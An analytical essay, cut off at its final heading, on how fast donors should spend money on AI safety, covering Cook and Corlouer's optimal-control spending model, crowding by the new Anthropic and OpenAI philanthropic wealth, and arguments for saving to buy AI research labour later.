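
Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d, which Cook set at 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the preparation useless. At that rate, success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022.

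### What the best schedule has to satisfy

To find the schedule with the highest U, Cook and Corlouer used optimal control, a branch of mathematics for choosing a whole path over time. The method gives each stock a shadow value, which is the amount by which one more unit of it at time t would raise U. If v_M, v_R and v_I are the shadow values of money, research and influence, the Hamiltonian combines the benefit at each moment with the value of the changes in the stocks:

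H = Q × p × e^(−dt) + v_M × M′ + v_R × R′ + v_I × I′

The best schedule must meet these conditions:

- **∂H/∂x_R = 0 and ∂H/∂x_I = 0.** The last dollar spent on research must be worth as much as the last dollar spent on influence, and as much as a dollar saved. Otherwise the funder could do better by moving money between them.
- **v_M′ = −∂H/∂M, v_R′ = −∂H/∂R and v_I′ = −∂H/∂I.** For money, this means that the shadow value falls at the rate of interest. If a dollar can become $1.10 by next year, next year's dollar must be worth about 10% less, or the funder would want to change how much she saves. The value of research falls as the possible arrival dates pass, because research can't help with an arrival that has already happened.
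- **M(T) = 0, v_R(T) = 0 and v_I(T) = 0.** By the last date in the calculation, T, the funder has spent everything, and more research or influence would be worth nothing. Cook and Corlouer set M(T) to zero themselves, to force all the spending into the period they studied.

The shadow-value equations are missing their minus signs. One of the two published versions also gives Q as 1 + exp(−l(S − S₀)), which can't be a probability because it is always greater than 1.

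A simpler case, which we can solve by hand, shows how the conditions work. Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving every year, the funder buys only research, and each unit of research raises the chance of success by the same amount. She should then spend a constant share of her remaining money each year:

s = (h + d − η × r)/(1 − η)

With η = 0.3, a 2% discount rate and 8.5% interest, the share depends on the median wait as follows.

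| Median wait for AGI | Share of remaining money to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 49% |
| 4 years | 24% |
| 8 years | 12% |
| 18 years | 4.7% |
| 28 years | 2.8% |

Obsolescence doesn't appear in this formula. If research loses value at a steady rate and the expected wait for AGI never changes, it loses the same amount of value before AGI arrives no matter when the funder pays for it. Obsolescence favours spending later only if the funder expects the wait to get shorter.

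The full model has no such formula. Cook and Corlouer solved it numerically, and they warn that their method doesn't always find the best schedule. Because the success curve is S-shaped, the method can stop at a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### Results for nine cases

Cook and Corlouer combined the three levels of difficulty with median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, assuming the funder gets no fire alarm. The figure in brackets is the improvement in U over spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

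| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (37.6%) | 18% (18.4%) | 15% (11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (39.3%) | 12% (14.9%) | 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (12.3%) | 8% (5.85%) | 5% (1.55%) |

All nine rates exceed the 3% or less that they thought the AI safety community was spending in 2022. In each case, about half the money goes to research and half to influence, although spending on influence falls faster after 2030 as influence becomes more expensive.

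A harder alignment problem calls for faster spending if the median forecast for transformative AI is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. The likely reason is that a funder facing a hard problem has to get far up the S-curve before her money achieves much. She can let the fund grow first if she has decades, but not if she has only eight years.

The rates in the table are approximate, and Cook and Corlouer's figures are inconsistent. They give the rate for the hard case as 5%, 6.5% and 9% in different places with a 2050 median, and as 8% and 6% with a 2040 median. One version of their report gives the gain over the community's spending as 15% to 50% in one place and 18% to 40% in another, but the gains in their table run from 1.55% to 39.3%. It also gives a gain of about 30% for the medium case with a 2040 median, twice the 14.9% in that table. The other version's summaries are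 more cautious, though its "generally at least 5%" does not cover the hard case with a 2050 median.

In the hard case with a 2030 median, spending only the interest does slightly worse than spending 4% a year. The best schedule is 15% better than the first and 12.3% better than the second. This result is harder to explain, because the interest starts at 20% a year, which is much closer to the best rate of 35%. It could be a mistake, or an S-curve could cause it, because a moderate rate may be too slow if transformative AI arrives early and leave too little money if it arrives late.

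These gains are relative, so an improvement of 14.9% would raise a 28% chance of success to about 32%. Cook and Corlouer also calculated U for different starting budgets. U is 0.317 with $4 billion, 0.219 with half as much, and 0.668 with ten times as much. If those figures apply to the medium case with a 2040 median, a funder using the best schedule could match the U of the constant 4% schedule with roughly four-fifths of the money.

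### What changes the rate

A higher discount rate makes the funder spend faster, because she gives less weight to scenarios where transformative AI arrives late. Cook's 2% looks high for this purpose. He cites a synthesis of forecasts that puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 18%, which is only about 0.25% a year, although he also wanted to allow for unknown risks. In the simple formula above, using 0.25% instead of 2% lowers the spending rate by 2.5 percentage points. This makes little difference if the median wait for transformative AI is two years, but it halves the spending rate if the median wait is eighteen years.

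In the full model, funders also spend at a higher rate when their money grows faster. This is surprising because faster growth rewards saving, and in the simple formula higher interest does lead to slower spending. The difference probably comes from the S-curve. A funder whose money grows by 20% a year can spend heavily now and still have enough later to make success likely, and beyond that point more money adds little. The same reasoning would explain why richer funders spend a larger share of their money.

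Estimates of future investment returns vary widely. Dickens usually assumes a 5% real return. A commenter on his 2026 model thought 50% to 100% a year was reasonable for funds that invest in AI, given their past performance. Dickens replied that several years of very high returns are, if anything, weak evidence of lower future returns.

The spending rate is also higher when returns diminish more slowly (larger η). If influence and research are very poor substitutes, the funder spends quickly to build influence, which Cook thought was the scarcer of the two. If they are perfect substitutes, she spends almost everything on research.

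Cook and Corlouer tested "highly serial" research by setting α_R to −0.5, which makes research more expensive as the stock grows, and highly parallel research by setting it to 0.5. Both changes raised the spending rate, and they left the serial result for later work. The test barely tests serial depth, because the equations don't make any step wait for another. Changing α_R also changes how productive all research is. With 25 units of research already done, −0.5 cuts the output of new spending to a fifth and 0.5 multiplies it by five.

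All of these results come from varying one input at a time. In November 2022, Cook instead ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws nearly all the inputs at random from their likely ranges and finds the spending policy that does best on average. If the funder has to spend the same share every year, the best share is 4% to 6%. If she can change it once, in 2030, the best shares are about 8% a year before then and 6% afterwards. Cook used few samples and called the results preliminary.

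The simulation supports fast spending much less strongly than the nine cases do. In those cases, the best schedule is up to 39.3% better than spending a constant 4% a year, but in the simulation 4% is within the best range of constant shares. The simulation lets the funder spend some money after a fire alarm, and Cook thought the rates would probably be higher without that option. Even so, a donor who is unsure of most of the inputs has better support for spending 5% to 8% a year than for spending 30%.

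A donor can also lose a lot by being wrong about timelines. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared two timeline distributions, with medians of 2027 and 2039. If a funder goes from near certainty in the later distribution to near certainty in the earlier one, changing her spending to match raises U by about 40%, judged by her new beliefs. For the opposite shift, the gain is about 20%. (Cook writes in his discussion of the charts that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain, which doesn't fit these figures.) Small changes of opinion matter much less. Someone who raises the probability she gives the earlier distribution from 40% to 60% gains very little by changing her schedule, so further research on timelines is most valuable to people who are already confident.

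### Betting on late or early arrival

Because people will have done little work by the time of an early arrival, extra work to prepare for one is especially valuable with a logarithm but may be almost worthless on an S-curve. In an invented example, the better schedule depends on the starting point. AGI has a 60% chance of coming early and a 40% chance of coming late, and l is 0.1. A fast schedule adds 20 units of preparedness by the early date and 50 by the late one, while a patient schedule adds 5 by the early date and 75 by the late one.

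| Chance of success today | Schedule | Chance if early | Chance if late | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fast | 45% | 94% | 65% |
| 10% | Patient | 15% | over 99% | 49% |
| 0.1% | Fast | 0.7% | 13% | 6% |
| 0.1% | Patient | 0.2% | 64% | 26% |

When today's chance of success is 10%, the fast schedule is much better. When it is 0.1%, nothing the funder does can make an early arrival of transformative AI go well, so she should plan for a late one, even though it is less likely.

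Cook and Corlouer found such a bet in their model with a 2030 median. They set today's chance of success at 0.1%, the discount rate at 0.5% and ρ at 0.8, which lets research largely replace influence. The bet is worthwhile only if the funder can reach the steep part of the curve within a few decades and either doesn't need much influence or can still buy it cheaply later. If she can't reach the steep part this century, she should spend at a steadier rate.

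This matters for people who think alignment is very hard. Someone who agrees with Soares that the field needs decades of serial research might put today's chance of success well below 1%, and could reasonably save money in case AGI arrives late, even while expecting it soon. Cook and Corlouer consider this an exception, and in most of their cases a funder who expects AGI soon should spend soon.

The model's best schedule can focus on an early arrival even when the funder expects AGI to come late. Their example has medium difficulty, a median arrival date of 2050 and ρ close to zero. At that value of ρ, a funder whose influence falls to a tenth needs nearly five times as much research to stay equally prepared. If influence also fades quickly or soon becomes expensive, she may not be able to afford enough influence for a late arrival. She then spends heavily now to prepare for an early arrival,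 which is less likely but easier to influence. Cook and Corlouer suggested in 2022 that the best time to buy influence might already have passed.

### Why the rates differ so much

The donors in Dickens's 2021 model spend 5% of their money a year when the median date for AGI is ten years away, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model spends 25% to 35% a year when it is eight years away. The two-year difference explains little of this gap. Dickens's donors save because they will enjoy the money after AGI arrives, whereas Cook and Corlouer's funder gets no value from money left over then.

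The models also differ in whether money buys less when it is spent quickly. In Dickens's model, donors can turn any amount of money into research at once, so they lose nothing by waiting and then buying a lot. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets much less for her money if she spends it all in a short time, so she has to start earlier. She also buys influence, which becomes more expensive every year, and her fund grows quickly enough to replace much of what she spends.

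Cook and Corlouer built an alternate model whose rates are closer to those of Dickens. In this one, the community has a stock of capacity K, which includes money, people, skills and trust, and uses some of it for direct work C:

K′(t) = r(t) × K(t) − x(t)

C′(t) = x(t)^η × c(t) − λ_C × C(t)

Here x is the rate at which the community uses up capacity. Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. Direct work fades at a rate of 0.5, so 61% of it is still useful after one year and 37% after two. (The paper gives the 37% figure without allowing for the second year.) If the median date for transformative AI is 2030, the community should use 5% to 10% of its capacity each year on direct work, and if the median is 2040 or 2050, no more than about 3%.

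These rates are compatible with the much higher ones in the main model because the two models count spending differently. A grant to train researchers counts as spending in the main model but as building capacity in the alternate model. A funder could spend 12% of her money a year and put most of that into growth, which would fit both models.

In the alternate model, the community does the most direct work after the date on which AGI is most likely to arrive. One reader found this so counterintuitive that he wondered whether it discredited the model. The result probably comes from the log-normal distribution of arrival dates, in which the most likely date is long before the median. For the distribution with a 2040 median, the most likely date is around 2027. A community that grows by at least 20% a year has good reason to do most of its direct work later than that.

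### Weaknesses of the 2022 model

Users have to supply about forty inputs, and Cook's values are quick guesses. The steepness of the success curve may be the hardest to estimate, because nobody can observe it. Cook and Corlouer used 0.1 for the medium case but gave 0.15 as their own estimate in the appendix. They measured preparedness in units they called "semi-arbitrary".

They considered the lack of outside research the model's biggest weakness. Research in the model grows only when the funder pays for it, so universities, governments and AI companies contribute nothing. They defended this by arguing that a little outside research can be ignored, and that if there is a lot of it, the funder's schedule doesn't matter. That leaves out the cases in between, where outside research moves the funder along the S-curve. This may make her money more valuable if success is unlikely, by bringing her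 to the steep part of the curve, but it makes her money less valuable if success is already likely.

Including outside research might have strengthened Cook and Corlouer's conclusion. Dickens (2020) modelled a similar question earlier in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* and found that giving later looks better in the simplest case, with no outside spending and no growth in the movement. More outside spending or more movement growth favours giving now.

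The case for spending quickly is probably weaker than the model implies, because the model assumes that η stays constant. If shortages of grant assessors and good large projects ease, η will rise over time, and a funder would do better to spend some money on easing those shortages and save more of the rest. The equations also let the funder increase spending instantly. Going from 3% to 35% of $4 billion means going from $120 million to $1.4 billion a year. With η = 0.3, this would double research output immediately, before any organisation had time to hire anyone.

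One reader doubted that such an increase would help. He thought funders might already be supporting every project that seemed worthwhile, and that spending so freely could give the movement a reputation for extravagance. The model can't represent either problem because it assumes that more spending always produces more research and influence.

Cook and Corlouer also assumed that AI capabilities and safety research don't affect each other. Safety spending could attract attention and investment to AI, while better AI could speed up safety research. They expected that leaving out these effects would have little effect on the results.

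Another reader, who had modelled spending over time himself, approved of the general approach for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of it also has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes the calculation a game theory problem. He also thought the model contained mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of spending after a fire alarm seemed to depend on the unit of money. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending, which answers that example but not the broader concern about mistakes in the model.

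### Inputs from 2022 that no longer hold

Bankman-Fried's fortune inflated two of the model's inputs. Without it, the same method gives about $2.3 billion for AI safety in 2022 instead of at least $4 billion, and the movement's wealth had grown by about 6% a year since 2015 instead of about 20%. Both changes lower the model's best spending rate.

Timelines have changed in the other direction. In October 2022, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, for the first general AI system was 2040. By February 2026, it was April 2033, according to a copy of the question saved by Longterm Wiki. That was about seven years away, nearly as far off as 2030 was when Cook and Corlouer wrote. A donor who accepts that forecast should therefore use the 2030 column of their table, which gives rates of 25% to 35%, compared with the 13% she would get from the simple formula.

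Influence has probably also become more expensive. OpenAI has about ten times as many employees as it had in 2021, so a connection that once gave someone a say in its decisions may now give them much less. Cook estimates that influence bought in late 2022 has lost almost two-thirds of its value.

The assumption that AI doesn't help with safety research looks less plausible than it did in 2022. If AI labour soon becomes much cheaper and better, saved money will buy more research than the equations imply, and the best spending rate now could be lower.

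The nine cases do not cover someone who accepts November's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. With a median wait of two years, the simple formula gives a spending rate of 49%. A $2.3 billion fund would pay out nearly $1 billion in its first year, about twelve times the $80 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) spent on AI risk in 2021. At that rate, the donor's main difficulty would be finding enough good projects.

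## How other donors' future money changes the best time to give

Cook and Corlouer's model has a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety, so it leaves out what other donors will spend. If other donors are about to give far more than they do now, a real donor may achieve more by spending before their money arrives, even if she would save some of her own were she the only donor.

### One donor and the whole community

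Suppose the good that donors do in a period rises with the logarithm of everything they spend in it. If the others spend G, a gift of g adds

b × ln((G + g)/G)

where b is how much the period matters. For a small gift, this is close to b × g/G, so a donor's effect is roughly her share of the total. Now suppose two periods matter equally, her savings grow by a factor R between them, and the others' spending goes from G₁ to G₂. If her gift is small, she should give in the first period when

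G₂/G₁ > R

In other words, she should give now if other people's giving will grow faster than her investments.

In a hypothetical example, donors have $10 billion between them, and money doubles between the two periods. One person controlling all of it would spend $5 billion now and let the rest grow to $10 billion to spend later. But our donor controls only $1 billion, which she can give now or turn into $2 billion for later. The table shows how much each choice adds, in log units.

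| Others spend now | Others spend later | Gain if she gives now | Gain if she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $16 billion | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| $4.5 billion | $9 billion | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | 0.12 | 0.69 |

If other donors already follow the best schedule for the whole community, an individual donor's timing makes no difference. If they save too much, she should give everything now, and if they spend too fast, she should save everything.

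This assumes the other donors' plans are fixed, but they may react to hers. In the first row, suppose they cut their present spending by 50 cents for every dollar she gives now and save that money for later. Her gift would then add 0.47 instead of 0.69. If they cut it by a full dollar, her gift would add 0.12, the same as if she had waited.

The rule also assumes that returns diminish within each period. If good projects left unfunded this year will still be available next year, returns depend instead on the total work done before transformative AI arrives, as in Cotton-Barratt's version of logarithmic returns. Other people's future donations then reduce the value of a donor's gift equally whether she gives now or later, so they give her no reason to hurry. They affect when she should give only if opportunities disappear, for example because a would-be founder takes another job.

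### Manifund's billion-dollar example

Manifund uses this reasoning to argue against saving. It imagines a donor who could give $1 billion this year and provide half of all philanthropic funding, or wait for her investments to grow tenfold. It assumes future donors already hold enough AI stock to give $100 billion a year. Their stock also grows tenfold, so her $10 billion would join a pool of about $1 trillion a year. Her share would fall from 50% to about 1%. Under the logarithmic formula, giving now does about 70 times as much good as waiting.

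The tenfold gain doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies her money and everyone else's equally. If the others held cash, their pool would stay at $100 billion, and giving now would be only about seven times as good. The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. In Manifund's original example, giving now is about ten times as good under Cook and Corlouer's power law with an η of 0.3.

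A larger problem with Manifund's comparison is that its two pools cover different causes. Americans alone gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $1 billion could be half of the total only in a small field such as AI safety. The $100 billion a year would be for every cause, and it is also a high figure. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion for all causes.

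Based on this and other arguments, Manifund concludes that a large donor should give 30% to 50% of her budget before the end of 2029, compared with the roughly 5% MacAskill had suggested. To judge how much of that difference is justified by crowding, we need to know how much safety donors spend now and how much of the new wealth will also go to safety.

### What safety donors have spent

The field began with a few private donors. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, names the investor Peter Thiel as an early lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research, a large sum for the field at the time.

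Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, became the main funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy spent about $80 million on AI risk in 2021. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

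Growth from $80 million to $1 billion in five years is about 66% a year, although the two figures cover somewhat different categories. A donor who had invested in 2021 at 20% a year would have two and a half times as much money today, but the pool is more than twelve times as large. By the share rule, her gift would have done about five times as much good in 2021 as it would today. Early investors in Anthropic, who include Moskovitz, are probably an exception, because the company's value has grown so much.

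Commitments overstate this year's spending because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting group Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three. But the $1 billion leaves out other funders. Rough public estimates put total philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 at between $1.5 billion and $2 billion.

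Coefficient Giving is growing in its other causes too. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, up by more than half. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with chief executive Alexander Berger, reports that the 2026 total is on track to reach $2 billion.

The donors say they plan to spend faster. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, said Coefficient Giving renewed its commitment partly because Good Ventures has more assets and wants to spend them more quickly. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that she and her colleagues remind themselves to "move faster to spend down our resources".

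Coefficient Giving's reasons include the one in Manifund's example. It expects more philanthropic money to enter its fields and wants organisations to be ready to use it. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving considers money now worth more than money in two years. Under the share rule, later money only makes a gift less important, but a grant that builds an organisation able to use later money well becomes more valuable as that money grows.

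### The fortune that vanished

Expected money has failed to arrive before. Sam Bankman-Fried began giving on a large scale in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund, and people left jobs to start safety organisations, expecting grants to continue. His exchange collapsed that November, weeks after Cook and Corlouer had included his fortune in their count. The new organisations then had to compete for what the remaining donors could give, and projects had to meet a higher standard to get funded.

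A donor who followed the share rule in October 2022 would have expected Bankman-Fried's money to crowd out her own, and would have made the mistake of hurrying to give first. Without his fortune, the 2022 estimate of money for AI safety falls from at least $4 billion to about $2.3 billion. If spending fell in the same proportion, a dollar saved until 2023 had at least 70% more effect than she would have expected.

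Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that, according to the head of Wild Animal Initiative, an animal welfare charity, effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The next wave of money comes from several thousand people, but most of their wealth depends on two companies in the same industry.

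### The wealth now waiting

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued that pledge at the price from the last private funding round. At the public offering price, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion.

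*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the two sources besides the founders' pledge. Anthropic gave 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which Anthropic will match with about $53 billion more (both valued at $95 a share). At the 23 November price, the fund, the pledges and the match were worth about $144 billion. The founders' pledge brings the total to about $260 billion.

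The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held another $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its year-end assets, but it had started the year with only about $14 million. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

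Only part of this money will go to AI safety. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety, estimated in 2026, before Anthropic's shares went on sale, that almost $100 billion was available for it, mostly from Anthropic. He also mentioned another person's estimate of about $40 billion, which he thought reasonable. Safety nonprofits were using about $1 billion a year, or about 1% of the higher estimate and 2.5% of the lower one.

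Stein-Perlman thought good grants were still available, but that they were several times worse than the average grant because donors had already funded the best projects. This roughly matches a power law with an η of 0.3, where the marginal dollar achieves 30% as much as the average one. He expected the value of another grant to fall further, by about half, if annual spending doubled, as logarithmic returns imply.

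He also expected spending to reach about $2 billion a year by the time Anthropic's shareholders could sell freely. He advised donors to spend more now, provided they expected to receive some of the new money or to largely share the aims of those who would. Such donors can treat the later money as part of their own plan, so the single-owner schedule also implies that they should spend faster today.

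Using his figures, we get a more modest advantage than Manifund's 70-fold one. Suppose safety donors spend $1.5 billion this year, and in two years are giving away 10% a year of either $40 billion or $100 billion. Their annual spending will then be $4 billion or $10 billion, which is 2.7 or 6.7 times this year's. A small donor who waits those two years would need returns of about 63% a year to break even in the first case and 158% in the second.

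Stein-Perlman believes that someone who invests well can expect to earn more than 100% a year. But if those returns come from AI companies, the other donors' money that this investor is trying to outgrow will grow too, because those donors hold the same kind of shares.

### Money that arrives late or loses value

Much of the new wealth can't be donated yet. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for most of theirs. The Public Benefit Fund hasn't announced a timetable. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which provide the tax benefit of a gift immediately but have no deadline for passing the money on to a charity.

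During these delays, a donor with ready money faces little competition, so she loses little to crowding by waiting a few months. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, much of the pledged money will come too late to crowd anyone. She should still give soon in that case, but because AI would arrive so soon rather than because of crowding.

The amounts also change from day to day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. Over the same days, the estimated value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match fell by $12 billion, several times what safety donors will spend this year. The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

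Even a modest chance of a crash makes saving much more valuable, because a dollar achieves more when total spending is low. If safety spending grows from $1.5 billion to $10 billion a year, a dollar kept in cash until then will achieve 15% as much as a dollar given now. If there is a 30% chance that the new money never comes and spending stays at $1.5 billion, the expected figure rises to 41%. Saving has this advantage only if the donor's savings survive the crash. If the donor holds AI shares, they will lose money in the cases where it would have been most useful.

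### Money for other purposes

Even if the wealth keeps its value, its owners may not spend it on alignment. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. It suggests the Public Benefit Fund might support traditional nonprofits, give money directly to particular groups of people, or help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Some employees are interested in global health or animal welfare, and charities in both fields are preparing for larger gifts.

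The OpenAI Foundation also spreads its money widely. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, announced at least $1 billion over a year for disease research, jobs, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists model safety as one of the resilience programme's four areas, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. At the time, the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants.

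Crowding may therefore be much worse for some safety projects than for others. An organisation that tests AI companies' models may refuse money from those companies or their foundations to protect its independence. Anthropic says it will not use the shares in its fund for lobbying or political giving, although it has separately given $40 million this year to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A donor who supports independent testers or political work can expect her share of the funding to shrink more slowly than if she funded technical research, so crowding gives her less reason to hurry.

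### Giving faster than donors can judge

A donor who rushes to give before the others may also choose worse projects. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and now usually requires only one person besides the main investigator to approve a grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for a new institute meant to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of the alignment method called debate.

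Coefficient Giving says that it still rejects many good proposals and that staff time is the main limit on its work. This suggests it has not run out of projects, but nobody can yet know how good the extra grants are, because most of them are only a few months old. Large, quick grants can also attract applicants who adjust their plans to whatever donors will pay for, and these applicants are harder to screen out when each investigator handles more money.

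A donor can compare what she gains by giving before others do with what she loses by choosing projects in a hurry. If safety spending will grow by a factor of 2.7 while her savings grow by half, a grant now is worth 1.8 times as much as an equally good one later. She should wait if more time would let her find projects more than 1.8 times as good. If spending will grow by a factor of 6.7 instead, the later projects would have to be about 4.5 times as good.

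### Companies and governments

Like donors, AI companies and governments pay for safety work. The companies employ many of the researchers and can spend on a scale that few donors match. In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), though that money is for protecting essential services, not for alignment. Governments have founded safety institutes, which Berger says have struggled to keep their staff.

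If company research does the same job as research funded by donors, it belongs in G. If companies spend a constant $3 billion a year on such work, growth in donations from $1.5 billion to $10 billion raises the total from $4.5 billion to $13 billion. That is a factor of 2.9 instead of 6.7, so the growth in donations is a weaker reason to give now. If company spending also grows tenfold, the total rises to $40 billion, a factor of 8.9, and the reason to give now is stronger than when only donations are counted.

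Company money is a poor substitute for donations in some kinds of work. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that companies spend substantial amounts on safety but that society also needs independent institutions to evaluate their models. Berger thinks donors can build expertise in evaluation before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire these experts. A donor who funds such work now competes mainly with a few other foundations, and she can't count on companies to fund it if she waits.

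## Saving money to buy AI research labour

The faster a donor spends money on hiring people, the less she gets for each dollar, because good researchers are scarce and organisations take time to grow. If AI could eventually do the research, she might instead keep her money invested until then and buy a great deal of work in a few months. In 2026 MacAskill argued that large donors should mostly do this, and he discussed the idea with his colleague Tom Davidson in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes very fast.

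### The case for waiting

MacAskill thinks that a donor who takes transformative AI seriously should expect her investments to grow enormously, plausibly 10 to 100 times, because markets don't seem to have priced it in. Tenfold growth over five years is 58% a year, and hundredfold growth is 151%. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so a hundredfold rise would make it worth more than the world now produces in a year. A donor would probably reach the top of his range only if she invested in smaller companies, invested borrowed money, or AI had already made the economy much larger.

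A commenter on Manifund's reply objected that such returns are as hard to predict as the results of a grant, and that anyone who could reliably get them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. But an investment can be worth making even if its return is unreliable. If it has a one in five chance of growing tenfold and otherwise loses half its value, it multiplies a donor's money by 2.4 on average. She would also gain mainly if AI advances quickly, when she would have most use for the money, although other donors with AI shares would be richer then too.

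Cook and Corlouer consider a funder who gets no value from money left over when AGI arrives, so she plans to have spent it all by then. MacAskill thinks donors should instead spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Cognitive work would be cheap by then, other prices would shift, and donors who adapted faster than large institutions might find what the podcast calls "crazy philanthropic bargains". MacAskill and Davidson also consider a world where only a small elite has superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and a donor might pay to give other people access.

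The same disagreement came up a year earlier. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), a biologist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether to donate faster. Caleb Maresca replied that AI might replace almost all human labour, leaving billions of people without work or savings while returns on capital rose. He said a donor who had saved could then help them. Cook thought money would probably be useless by then. He thought human disempowerment or extinction was the most likely result, and suspected that even the good outcomes would look little like normal life.

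Jackson Wagner expected a transition between these two states, in which roughly human-level AI would rapidly change the economy while ordinary people could still influence the future. Donors would be richer and know better what mattered, but many more people would be trying to help. MacAskill's argument depends on such a transition lasting long enough for donors to spend their money.

It also depends on AI workers that can fully replace human ones, so that an organisation can grow without recruiting. Such workers would raise η in Cook and Corlouer's power law, so fast spending would waste less money. If η were 0.9 instead of their 0.3, spreading $100 million over ten years would produce only 26% more research than spending it in one year, so a donor would lose little by spending everything late.

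Finally, donors could choose what the AI workers study. MacAskill and Davidson suggest biodefence, information security and interpretability, as well as neglected subjects that can be studied without experiments or fieldwork. They mention population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people, and social choice theory, which asks how a group should turn its members' preferences into one decision. Building a field of human researchers in either subject could take decades, but a donor with good enough AI labour might not have to recruit anyone.

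### What waiting saves

How useful it is to wait for faster AI depends on whether the donor is short of time or money. Suppose a task takes one team 60 months at today's speed, and better AI doubles the team's speed every year. If the team does nothing for w months and then works at the speed AI has reached, without upgrading again, it finishes at month

w + 60/2^(w/12)

The best wait is 21.5 months. By then the team works about 3.5 times as fast, so the task takes another 17.3 months and ends at month 38.8. If the team instead starts now and upgrades throughout, it finishes at the month T for which

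∫₀ᵀ 2^(t/12) dt = 60

This gives a T of 25.9. The table compares these plans with two others.

| Plan | Work starts | Work ends | Months of paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, never upgrade | now | month 60 | 60 |
| Wait, then keep the speed reached | month 21.5 | month 38.8 | 17.3 |
| Wait, then upgrade throughout | month 21.5 | month 33.5 | 12 |
| Start now, upgrade throughout | now | month 25.9 | 25.9 |

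Waiting is better than starting now only if a team that starts now can't switch to newer AI models later, and only for tasks that would take more than 17.3 months at today's speed. A researcher who can use each new model as it comes out should start at once, because she can't save working time now to use later.

A donor can save her money and buy AI research labour later. Say she can afford only twelve months of work, and a month costs the same whenever she buys it. If she starts now, her money runs out with 29% of the task done. If she waits 21.5 months, the same money pays for the whole task, and her savings earn interest in the meantime.

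The date of transformative AI can reverse this advantage. If it arrives at month 24, a team that started at once has finished 87% of the task, while a team that waited 21.5 months has finished 15%. If the donor with twelve months' money can fund only one team at a time, she would do best to pay for the second year, which would complete 58% of the task, but she would need to know the date in advance. She could do better by paying for four teams in the last three months, provided the task divides perfectly between them. Research with serial depth, where each step depends on the last, does not divide this way.

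### Five per cent or half by the end of 2029

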